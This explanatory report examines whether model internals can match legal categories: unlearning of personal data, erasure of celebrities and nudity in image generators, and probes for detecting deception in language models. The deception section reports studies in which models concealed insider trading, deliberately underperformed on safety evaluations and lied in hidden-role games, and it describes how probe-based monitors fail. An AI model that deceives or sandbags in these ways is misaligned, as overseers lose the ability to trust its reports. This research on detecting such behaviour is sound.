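| 4B, facts about the forgotten people | 10.5 | 98.6 | 44.8 |
| 4B, clues from relationships | 24.4 | 71.1 | 75.6 |
| 4B, facts about everyone else | 9.5 | 100 | 93.7 |
| 8B, facts about the forgotten people | 8.1 | 98.6 | 14.3 |
| 8B, clues from relationships | 28.9 | 71.1 | 33.3 |
| 8B, facts about everyone else | 7.7 | 100 | 64.0 |

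In the smaller model, relationships revealed as much as before. The larger model came close to its state before learning the profiles, but it lost over a third of its answers about the other 55 people.

For facts that the 8B model had previously recalled in both directions, it could still supply the fact 4% of the time when given the person, but it could supply the person 60% of the time when given the fact. A company that tested only whether the model could supply facts about a given person would have reported near-total success.

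Some of the study's other results are weaker. After unlearning, several models became more likely to confirm that two pieces of evidence belonged to the same person. But "yes" was always the correct answer in that test, so the models may only have become more likely to say "yes" in general. The forgotten person's medication could be recovered in nearly every case, mostly because 41 of the 60 people took none. The models also learned the profiles in one round of fine-tuning, whereas a real person's data may be scattered across years of web pages.

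### Erasing celebrities from image generators

Results for faces look much better. Tian and colleagues used their text-encoder method to erase 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A celebrity detector then recognised none of them in the generated pictures, but still recognised 100 other celebrities 89% of the time. However, the autoencoder's training data included the names of those 100 people, and all the test prompts used names. Carter's celebrity erasure worked less well when training left out descriptions, which suggests that prompts using descriptions should be tested separately.

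Early tests also used very few faces. Chatthee and colleagues point out that a study whose set-up they followed had tested celebrity erasure on three white male public figures. They instead used Barack Obama, Rihanna, Margot Robbie and David Beckham, a more varied group but still only four people. They also measured damage to 50 other celebrities, and found that existing methods preserve ordinary scenes better than people who resemble the person erased, such as Will Smith when Obama is removed. The choice of anchor matters here too, since "person", "African American" and "U.S. president" would each put different people at risk.

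Erasing many people makes this worse. Tu and colleagues found that as the number of erased celebrities grew, Stable Diffusion became worse at drawing a person at all. When they removed 30 celebrities along with objects and pornography, one older method cut recognition of the 30 to 0% and of 100 others to 0.5%. With their own method, which keeps its changes at right angles to the main directions for "person", recognition was 7.5% for the erased celebrities and 83.4% for the others.

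All three teams relied on a detector that recognises celebrities, so their tests say nothing about whether a private person's face can be removed.

### Hard cases

**Two people with one name.** Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in 2023 because Bing had merged him with Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had been convicted in a terrorism case. Blocking the name would have been unfair to others who share it. In late 2024 ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer", which many people have, because one of OpenAI's tools had flagged it by mistake.

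Retraining has a similar problem. Suppose two names produce the patterns $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in a hidden layer, and a training step of size $\eta$ aims to move the first person's representation in the direction $-g$. In a simplified case that Wang and Sun analyse, the two representations move by

$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\|\alpha\|^2 g, \qquad \Delta b = -\eta\,(\alpha \cdot \beta)\, g$$

If both patterns have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.6, the second person's representation moves 60% as far as the first's. If the names are identical and nothing in the text distinguishes the people, the two representations move equally far.

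A model probably has no unit for a private person who appears on only two web pages, and its latent for unknown names may fire when it reads that person's name. Neither would prove that the person's data is gone. For the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages, Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts but could reliably answer questions about only 63.3% of those. Even obscure Wikipedia facts are probably repeated more often than a private person's address, so these figures don't apply directly to private people, but they show why a model's failure to answer a question is poor evidence of erasure.

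A model can also harm a private person without having stored the harmful claim. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his sons. According to a complaint that the privacy group noyb filed in March 2025, the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Erasing those details from the model might not have prevented the false murder claim. If the model still treated his name as known after the erasure, it might even invent more, as Gemma did when Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "known" latent.

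In *Onassis v. Christian Dior* (1984), a New York court stopped an advertisement that used Barbara Reynolds, a look-alike of Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis. A model feature that responded to both women's faces would have fit that ruling. But the face alone doesn't determine which rule applies. Reynolds could still publish her own holiday photographs, and under the GDPR a photograph of Reynolds is her personal data.

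A former president can object to a fake advertisement but generally can't have an accurate account of his decisions in office erased, because Article 17 of the GDPR makes an exception for freedom of expression. An edit that removed everything about him would also make the model less accurate about laws, wars and other politicians. Some facts are about two people. For example, erasing the fact that Mary Lee Pfeiffer was Tom Cruise's mother for one of them also removes information about the other.

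### What one representation could serve

A company rule against any realistic picture of a particular celebrity would be the easiest to match with a single representation. The rule applies regardless of consent, purpose or truth, so a unit that responds to both the celebrity's name and their face covers most of what it forbids. A replica law is harder to match because it allows pictures that the person has agreed to, and often parody.

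The right to erasure requires more than removing the unit for a person's name, because the person must also be hard to find through documents, relationships and reversed questions. If the model has no such unit for someone, engineers would have to work from the facts about that person.

Defamation depends on whether a statement is true, so a model's representation of a person cannot identify defamation. A more useful target may be the latents for known and unknown names, which are not specific to any person. Strengthening the "unknown" signal for names the model has learned little about could make the model decline to answer instead of inventing a crime. The model would also refuse more harmless questions, and it could still repeat a false story about someone it has learned a lot about.

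## Sexual explicitness

A rule against pictures of naked people should be easier to match with a feature than a rule about one person, because viewers can usually tell whether a picture shows nudity. But laws on sexual images forbid narrower categories than nudity, and whether a picture breaks them depends partly on facts outside the picture.

### Obscenity

The American test for obscenity comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973). Miller had mailed unsolicited brochures for illustrated sex books to a restaurant, where the manager and his mother opened them. The Court held that a state may treat a work as obscene only if it meets three conditions:

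1. The average person, applying the standards of the community, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient (shameful or morbid) interest in sex.
2. The work shows or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines.
3. The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Juries may apply local standards to the first two conditions, so the same picture can be obscene in one place and lawful in another. The third condition depends on the rest of the work. The Court gave the example of medical books, which need graphic pictures of anatomy. But adding respectable material doesn't always make a work lawful. The Court repeated an earlier remark that a quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf would not redeem an obscene book.

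Nudity alone does not make a work legally obscene. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed a conviction for showing the film *Carnal Knowledge* in a cinema. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that "nudity alone is not enough", according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Jenkins v. Georgia*. Nudity isn't necessary either, since the obscenity test also covers written descriptions.

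### Intimate images without consent

Laws on intimate images mainly protect the person in the picture. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish certain intimate pictures of an identifiable person, including "digital forgeries", computer-generated intimate pictures that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. For forgeries of adults, the National Law Review lists four further conditions: the person did not consent to publication, the person did not voluntarily expose what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting, the picture does not concern a public matter, and publishing it either causes harm or is meant to.

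The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on "nudification" apps to the AI Act. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. A company breaks the ban if it offers a system for this purpose, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of a system it offers and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for large companies at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

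| Element | Which law uses it | Can a viewer find it in the picture? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual conduct | All three | Yes |
| Listed body parts | Take It Down Act, EU ban | Yes |
| Realism | Take It Down Act (forgeries), EU ban | Mostly |
| An identifiable person | Take It Down Act, EU ban | Partly, since someone has to recognise the person |
| Offence against community standards | Obscenity | No, the standards differ by place |
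| Serious value of the whole work | Obscenity | Only if the picture is the whole work |
| Consent | Take It Down Act, EU ban | No |
| Earlier public exposure, public concern, harm | Take It Down Act | No |
| Whether the system increased the nudity | EU ban | Only by comparison with the original picture |

The last row comes from an exemption for edits that neither expose more of a person's intimate parts nor change the nature of the sexual activity. For example, someone who only brightens an existing nude photograph does not break the ban. No one can tell from the finished picture alone whether the system added the nudity, but the system could compare that picture with the one the user uploaded.

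Even the visible elements differ between laws. The EU's list of intimate parts includes bare buttocks, but the American list, as given in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* on Eric Goldman's blog, does not. Neither list includes hair, although in Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, the researcher Silvia Semenzin points to AI-generated images of Muslim women without hijabs, which some people experience as a serious violation of privacy.

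### What researchers erase instead

Erasure studies replace these categories with a few words. Tian and colleagues erased "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual", following a 2024 paper on a method called MACE. Tu and colleagues took their four pornography concepts from the same paper. Chatthee and colleagues erased only "naked person", then tested the six phrases that combine "naked" or "nude" with "person", "woman" or "man".

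None of these words refers to consent, identity, community standards or artistic value, so the target differs from every legal category above, whatever the model has learned. Perfectly erasing "nudity" would remove Botticelli's *Birth of Venus* and anatomical drawings, which are lawful. Even if "naked person" were perfectly erased, the model could still produce sexually explicit pictures of partly clothed people, and some of these fall under the EU ban.

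A company may still choose to ban all nudity. It then doesn't have to check consent, and its rule is much closer to what researchers erase. The EU does not require a ban this broad. According to the regulation's preamble, the EU's ban should not stop companies from developing the technical capability to generate images. The preamble's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training models to refuse, and filtering outputs.

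### Counting armpits

The usual test uses 4,703 prompts from a benchmark called I2P to generate images, and a detector called NudeNet counts the exposed body parts in them. The prompts contain no explicit words but tend to produce inappropriate images, and sexual content is only one of the seven kinds of inappropriate content they cover.

In Tian and colleagues' study, the count includes armpits, bellies and feet. These make up 381 of the 743 detections for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, or 51%. The table adds up their figures in two ways, first with all eight of the detector's labels and then with only the labels that correspond to the EU's list of intimate parts (buttocks, female breasts and genitals):

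| Model | All eight labels | Parts on the EU's list |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 743 | 320 |
| Receler | 160 | 28 |
| MACE | 109 | 25 |
| CPE | 40 | 11 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23 | 2 |
| Tian and colleagues' method | 18 | 13 |

The ranking of the methods depends on which labels are counted. Tian and colleagues' method leaves the fewest body parts overall, but two older methods leave fewer of those that matter under the EU ban.

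The erasure was also uneven. With Tian and colleagues' method, detections of female breasts fell from 266 to 0, while detections of male genitals rose from 7 to 10. MACE cut the female detections to 16 and left the male detections at 7. The male counts are so small that chance or detector errors could explain them. But the pattern would also fit a model in which words such as "nudity" mostly stand for naked women.

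### Is there a representation of nudity?

These results are fairly good evidence that the model has a usable representation of nudity. The prompts contain no explicit words, yet several edits removed more than 90% of the detections on the EU's list. An edit that affected only the four keywords would not have removed so many.

However, the representation of nudity can overlap with those of other concepts. Tian and colleagues give the example of "nudity" and "person", which share latents because both carry information about the human body. In the video generator that Xie and colleagues studied, prompts about nudity were easier to separate from other prompts at some layers than at others, and the layer that worked best differed between concepts.

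The edits also fail to block some prompts. Tian and colleagues used an automated tool to search for prompts that bring back an erased concept. It succeeded in 12.6% of cases against their own method and in 66.9% against MACE. Chatthee and colleagues consider nudity especially vulnerable to such searches because so many related prompts can express it.

### What filters respond to

The detector's own errors affect all these scores. Safety filters use similar technology, and their mistakes show what can go wrong.

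Rando and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out how the filter released with Stable Diffusion worked. It used CLIP to turn each generated picture into a vector and blocked the picture if this vector was too similar to any of 17 stored concepts. All 17 were sexual, so the filter did not check for violence. Similarity to a concept such as "nude" also does not show whether the person pictured consented or whether the picture belongs in a museum catalogue.

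Commercial filters have made errors on medical pictures and women's bodies. In 2023, the journalists Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann tested several of them for *The Guardian*. Microsoft's tool rated a US National Cancer Institute photograph of a breast examination as explicitly sexual with 82% confidence, and Amazon's classified it as explicit nudity. Microsoft's tool also gave a photograph of Mauro bare-chested a low score for raciness, but the score rose to 97% when he put on a bra. The bra covered more skin, so the tool was probably responding to something associated with sexual pictures of women. A few photographs can't show how common such errors are.

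Filters can also miss an exception to a rule. In 2020, Instagram's automated system removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed women's nipples. The system had probably detected the nipples correctly, but the platform's rules allowed nudity for breast cancer awareness. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled that the removal was wrong. In 2018, Facebook apologised for rejecting a picture of the Venus of Willendorf, a prehistoric figurine. Its advertising rules made an exception for statues.

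Errors like these can distort erasure research. If a detector counts images of breast examinations as nudity, an erasure method will score better if it stops the model from producing them.

### Ordinary pictures of people

A low count of body parts can also mean that the model no longer draws people properly. When Tu and colleagues erased celebrities, objects and pornography together, an older method, FMN, reduced NudeNet's count to 0, but its pictures were often unusable noise. FMN's FID, which measures how far generated pictures are from real ones (lower is better), was 407.6, compared with 17.9 for Tu and colleagues' own method.

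The damage in Tian and colleagues' nudity test was much smaller. For pictures generated from 30,000 captions of everyday scenes, the average CLIP score was 31.0 for the unedited model, 30.4 for their method and 28.1 for AdvUnlearn, which did the most damage but also left the fewest intimate parts.

An average over everyday scenes can hide damage to the pictures most at risk, such as those of swimmers, wrestlers or mothers breastfeeding. If 5% of the captions describe such pictures and their scores fall by 6 points while all others stay the same, the average falls by only 0.3 points. Chatthee and colleagues measured damage to similar concepts when they erased celebrities and styles, but not when they erased nudity, because there is no standard set of concepts similar to nudity. The harm to lawful pictures of bodies is therefore largely unmeasured.

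Removing nudity from the training data can also make a model worse at depicting people. In 2022, Stability AI filtered adult content out of the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. It later acknowledged that the filter had sharply reduced the number of people in the data and made good pictures of people harder to generate, and it loosened the filter for version 2.1. In Tian and colleagues' test, version 2.1 still produced 205 detections on the EU's list, compared with 320 for version 1.4.

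### Categories that exist only as a combination

Like the invented statute on nude pictures, the EU ban applies only when several elements occur together. Suppose a generator makes 10,000 realistic pictures, of which 500 show intimate parts and 2,000 show an identifiable person. Forty show both, and 30 of those were made without the person's consent. Removing all nudity would stop the 30 unlawful pictures but also 470 lawful ones. Removing all identifiable people would stop the same 30 and 1,970 lawful ones. Removing only the combination would stop the 30 along with 10 lawful pictures made with consent.

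The combination is the best target but may be the hardest to edit. Take an edit that adds a change $\Delta$ to the cross-attention weights, like the edits to artists' names. Let $c_n$ be the vector for nudity and $c_p$ the vector for a person, and suppose that the vector for a prompt with both is simply their sum. If the edit leaves each concept alone, then $\Delta c_n = 0$ and $\Delta c_p = 0$, so

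$$\Delta(c_n + c_p) = \Delta c_n + \Delta c_p = 0$$

If a text encoder only added the vectors of two concepts, an edit that preserves both concepts would also leave their combination unchanged. Real text encoders do more than add, so the prompt's vector also contains a remainder $r$ that depends on how the two concepts occur together. Such an edit can affect the combination only through $r$, which may change with the wording of the prompt.

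*Erasing Concept Combination from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) addresses harmless concepts that form a harmful theme when combined, including cases where many combinations express the same theme. The method uses a language model to find these combinations, then trains the image generator to separate the features that occur together in them while keeping each concept available on its own. This is closer to what the EU ban requires than erasing "nudity", but it can't take account of consent.

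Nudification apps typically start from a photograph that the user uploads. The model can work without a stored representation of the victim, so erasing names from it would not protect her. An intimate picture also does not show whether the person in it consented. For systems intended to make such pictures with consent, the EU regulation calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent.

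### Material involving minors

Sexual material involving minors is the most serious case. The European Union bans AI systems that generate it under a separate provision, which applies regardless of consent and covers fully synthetic material. The legal definition depends on age, so no model's representation of nudity can match it.

*Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), from the child-safety organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human, recommends keeping depictions of children apart from adult sexual content in training data, because some models can combine concepts that they learned separately. Research on erasing combinations of concepts may offer a further safeguard, but developers can't test it as freely as the erasure of nudity, since producing sexual material that depicts children is generally a crime. The EU regulation allows for safety evaluations only where national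 law provides a defence for them.

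## Deception

Unlike nudity, which a viewer can usually recognize in a picture, a lie cannot be recognized from the sentence alone. Whether a sentence is a lie depends on what the speaker believed and wanted the listener to believe. To find deception inside a language model, researchers therefore need a definition of deception and a way to establish what the model believes.

### Lies, misleading truths and fraud

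The most widely accepted definition of lying has four conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). The speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies to his guards by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the man is somewhere else, but the guards find him there. Someone who sincerely repeats a falsehood isn't lying.

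People can also deceive without lying. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, lists three ways: making true statements that mislead, acting in ways that give a false impression, and withholding information so that someone draws a false conclusion. In an example of the first, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Withholding information is never a lie under the traditional definition, which requires a statement.

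Bluffs and role-play are harder to classify. A negotiator may say "That is the highest I can go" while being willing to pay more. The philosopher Thomas Carson argues that liars have to guarantee the truth of what they say, and that two hardened negotiators who expect each other to misstate their limits give no such guarantee, so their bluffs aren't lies. An actor says false things on stage without wanting the audience to believe them, so the traditional definition of lying excludes acting. Carson also counts as lies some statements that the traditional definition excludes. For example, a student who cheated tells a dean that he didn't, knowing that the dean won't believe him but punishes only students who confess.

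Fraud can also depend on a statement's consequences. In common-law countries, a claimant suing for fraud typically has to show that the defendant made a false statement about something important, knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true, and meant the claimant to rely on it. The claimant must also have relied on it and suffered a loss. Criminal law can be broader. England's Fraud Act 2006 applies even if nobody believes the false statement, and it treats a misleading statement as false if the speaker knows that it is or might be misleading. It also applies when only a machine receives the statement, whereas the traditional definition of lying requires the recipient to be a person.

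| Act | What the speaker believes | What the speaker aims at | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Anything | Anything | The statement is false |
| Lie (traditional definition) | The statement is false | The listener believes the statement | Nothing |
| Misleading truth | The statement is true but suggests something false | The listener believes the suggestion | Nothing |
| Deceptive omission | The listener lacks a relevant fact | The listener draws a false conclusion | The speaker stays silent about the fact |
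| Negotiator's bluff | The statement is false | A better deal | Both sides expect such statements |
| Role-play | The statement belongs to a part | A convincing performance | The audience knows it is a performance |
| Fraud (civil claim) | The statement is false or may be | The listener relies on it | An important false statement, reliance and a loss |

Reliance and loss are extrinsic facts. They usually come after the model has given its answer, so its activations can't contain them.

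### Why labelled examples are hard to obtain

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. A stick insect's appearance and an opossum's instinct to play dead both mislead predators, but only something like a poker player's bluff is strategic, because the player bluffs based on what the opponent will believe. To tell whether a model's behaviour is strategic, a researcher has to check whether the model would act differently if the listener's beliefs were different. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice has probably just learned a response to the name.

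Role-play can make it unclear whether an answer is dishonest. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and after a breach the president asks whether they are still secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, amid descriptions of the agent's posture and gaze. MASK would label the answer dishonest, although the model may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, but the question itself may have drawn the model's attention to how artificial the prompts were.

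A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop this identity. If the prompt really changed Gemini's belief, "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie. We can often infer what people and animals believe from their actions if we know what they want. It is much less clear what a chatbot wants, if anything, and its only actions in a conversation are more statements.

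One way round these problems is to use models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning contains a plan to deceive the user, the label is fairly clear. But a detector tested only on such cases may be responding to the written plan, and could miss deception that the model doesn't write down. Researchers could instead look for any statement that the model represents as false. Such statements are easier to produce on demand, but they include an actor's lines and exclude misleading truths like Mary's.

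A detector's AUC therefore measures its agreement with labels that may themselves be wrong.

### Truth directions and negated sentences

Many early studies tried to detect whether a statement is true, which is simpler than detecting deception. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that linear probes trained on true and false statements about one topic could also work on others. The direction such a probe uses is called a truth direction. However, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that truth probes from another study failed when the statements contained the word "not".

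Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, traced this failure through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on affirmative sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative sentences. On negated sentences, their AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they scored almost every false sentence above almost every true one. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds.

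A model with two directions, which Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024, explains how a probe can be so consistently wrong. Let $t$ be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. In a simplified version, the part of the activation that depends on truth is

$$h = a\,t\,g + b\,t\,p\,q$$

where $g$ and $q$ are directions of length 1 at right angles. The direction $g$ represents truth. The direction $q$ represents whether the city and the country belong together, since $tp$ is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

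In the affirmative training sentences, $p$ is always 1, so truth and belonging together can't be told apart. A probe that uses the difference between the average true and the average false activation will point along $w = ag + bq$. Its score for any sentence is then

$$w \cdot h = t\,(a^2 + p\,b^2)$$

For a negated sentence, the score is $t(a^2 - b^2)$, which has the wrong sign whenever $b$ is larger than $a$. Poulis and colleagues measured the share of truth-related variance that each direction explained, which corresponds to $a^2$ for $g$ and $b^2$ for $q$. At layer 7, the shares were about 0.1 for $g$ and 0.38 for $q$, so the score is $-0.28t$. At layer 12, both shares were about 0.33, so the two terms cancel. In later layers, $g$ explained more than $q$ and the sign was right.

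Further training can have a similar effect. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that in two base models, not yet trained as assistants, probes trained on simple statements rated false negated statements as more likely to be true than true ones. Fine-tuning corrected this. Other probes separated true and false negated statements perfectly even in the base models, so the models already contained the information, and the first probes had used the wrong direction in the models' activations to read it.

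Truth probes also generalize better in more capable models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B and succeeded on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, although any AUC above 0.5 (chance level) counted as success.

These results make it plausible that good models represent the truth of simple factual statements in a fairly unified way. But even with a perfect truth direction, a lie detector would wrongly flag an actor's false lines as deception and miss Mary's answer, which was true but misleading.

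### Probes for the intention to deceive

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tried to detect the intention to deceive. They instructed a model to be honest or dishonest and trained a probe to distinguish the two conditions from activations on simple factual statements. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) recount in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the probe's AUC exceeded 0.96 in more realistic tests, where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. However, the probe sometimes flagged completely honest answers as deceptive. Later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play, so they may partly detect the difference between reporting facts and making things up.

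Natarajan and colleagues studied what makes these probes succeed or fail. Their training data pairs the same factual sentence with a prompt to pretend to be an honest person and a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one. They left out the last five tokens of each sentence, so the probe's input included "The blue whale is the" but not the next word, "largest" or "smallest". They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompts, facts, layers and choice of tokens. The prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, and none of the other three factors explained more than 3%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt explained 71.0%.

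A large effect of the prompt doesn't show that different kinds of deception need different probes, because some prompts might simply be worse for every kind. To test this, the researchers wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffs, concealment, evasion and white lies, and compared the resulting probes on ten datasets:

| Probe | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Original prompt about honest and deceptive people | 0.689 |
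| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best probe for a kind of deception, chosen for each dataset | 0.797 |

The largest gain came on a part of MASK that tests whether models contradict facts they know. The original probe had an AUC of 0.374, worse than guessing, while a probe trained on prompts about lying under pressure reached 0.697. On a dataset where the model had explicit instructions to lie, the original probe scored 0.984, and the best alternative added only 0.001.

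The average of 0.797 is somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results on that dataset. If 16 probes were equally good and their measured AUCs varied independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score would be about 0.035 too high on average. To address this, the researchers also chose a probe on one half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe ranked first again in 45% of trials, compared with about 6% by chance. The differences between probes are therefore partly real, but choosing a probe this way requires labelled examples of the deception to be detected.

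A further test, which didn't require choosing a probe after the fact, used an artificial dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The probe trained for each kind beat the original probe on 12 of the 16 datasets, but it was among the best three on only 8. On evasion, hoaxes and forgery, many of the other probes also did well, which suggests that they share a signal. The deceptive answers came from a model instructed to deceive, so this test has the same problem with role-play as MASK.

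Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes on part of each dataset and tested them on the rest. These probes had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain information that separates the labels, and the weaker probes fail because they use the wrong direction. But a probe trained on a dataset can use anything that distinguishes its honest examples from its deceptive ones, so near-perfect scores don't show that the model represents deception as such.

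The researchers grouped the 16 probes by how similarly they scored the same answers and found four groups, which don't match legal or moral categories. The probe for forgery was grouped with those for white lies and exaggeration, while the one for counterfeits was in a group of its own. Bluffs, partial truths and outright lies were in the same group, although the philosophical definitions distinguish them.

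### When a probe gets the sign wrong

Probes can transfer even worse between kinds of lies. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, used examples of fabrication to train probes and tested them on four other kinds of deception. The table gives the AUC of an ordinary linear probe at two depths in Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The last column gives a ceiling, from a probe trained on half of the test dataset and tested on the other half:

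| What the model did | Early layer | Later layer | Ceiling (later layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented itself, for example as human, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denied knowing the user's gender, which it had learned to keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Gave a wrong answer to a question about hazardous knowledge | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denied knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

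An AUC of 0.13 is still informative, since reversing the probe's scores would give 0.87. But the reversal would make the same probe fail on the first dataset, so a company would have to know which kind of lie it was facing. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents fabrication and the denial of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler explanation may be that the probe responded to detailed, confident answers, which were fabrications in the training examples but honest in the last dataset.

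It is also unclear whether the denials are lies. Smith and colleagues note that models trained to refuse requests sometimes deny abilities they clearly have, and that nobody knows whether the models are aware of doing so. If a model has merely learned to say "I don't know how" whenever a topic looks dangerous, its behaviour may be closer to an opossum playing dead than to a poker player bluffing.

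Training on a wider range of lies did not solve the problem. Moustafa and colleagues also trained on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, but it was not the best training set for any of the four tests. They compared only two depths and did not test the differences for statistical significance.

### Evidence for a shared core

Researchers mostly study lies they have instructed a model to tell, whereas a company would worry about lies nobody asked for. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B. Each scenario gave the model a fact and a question about it. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to answer honestly or to deceive. In the spontaneous version, the scenario only gave the model a reason to deceive, and another language model judged whether it had done so.

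Luikham used the activations during the answers to calculate a deception direction for each version. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 for random directions. Even at 0.519, only about 27% of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

Probes trained on either spontaneous or instructed deception could usually detect the other. A probe trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed deception with 98.0% accuracy, giving honest and deceptive answers equal weight. A probe trained on instructed deception classified spontaneous deception with 89.3% accuracy, compared with 93.4% for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. Transfer was much worse when probes trained on instructed answers had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty; they recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and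 39% of spontaneous omissions.

Luikham also steered the model by subtracting a deception direction. Subtracting the one for instructed fabrication turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, compared with an average of 35% for random directions. The test included few fabrications (the reported percentages would fit 28 successes out of 29), but the difference is still large. However, the steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception were almost at right angles in the layer Luikham compared. The steering result therefore doesn't confirm that the component they share during the answers controls the deception. Luikham concludes that the best place to detect deception differs from the best place to change it.

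This is good evidence that telling a model to lie produces some of the same activity as giving it a reason to lie. The evidence comes from one model, and another language model wrote the scenarios. The judge's labels matched a human rater's on 82–85% of a sample, and it sometimes labeled an answer as an omission just for leaving out details the user didn't need.

### SAE latents labelled "deception"

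In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested latents labeled "deception" as possible detectors, using a game based on *Secret Hitler*, in which players have hidden roles. Each model received a transcript in which it secretly led one side and the other players demanded to know its allegiance. All 38 models lied at least once, although some played as few as two games.

In Gemma, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of these lies. Only a latent for secrecy was reliably active, which may simply reflect the subject of the game. The researchers also turned more than 100 deception-related latents in Llama 3.3 70B up and down, but the model kept lying about its role, even though the same tool could stop it from mentioning bananas.

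A language model usually labels a latent after reading passages that activate it. A latent that responds to stories about betrayal can therefore be labeled "deception" even if it plays no part when the model itself deceives someone. A narrower latent, such as one for hidden-role games, could also activate in place of a general deception latent (absorption), but DeLeeuw and colleagues didn't test this. Lying in such a game may also be closer to a negotiator's bluff than to fraud, so latents that stay inactive during the game might still activate when a model lies to a customer.

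In a second test, the team gave a model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information. Patterns of latents separated the cases where it made the trade from those where it refused. The latents that differed most included ones for securities regulation and financial transactions. Because a model can make an illegal trade without lying about it, these latents may only show whether the model is trading.

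Moustafa and colleagues tested an SAE for Gemma 2 27B without relying on labels for its latents, by training probes on all of them. Averaged over the four kinds of deception, an ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.50 on the model's activations and 0.48 on the latents, so splitting the activations into latents didn't make deception easier to find.

### One feature, a family or several things

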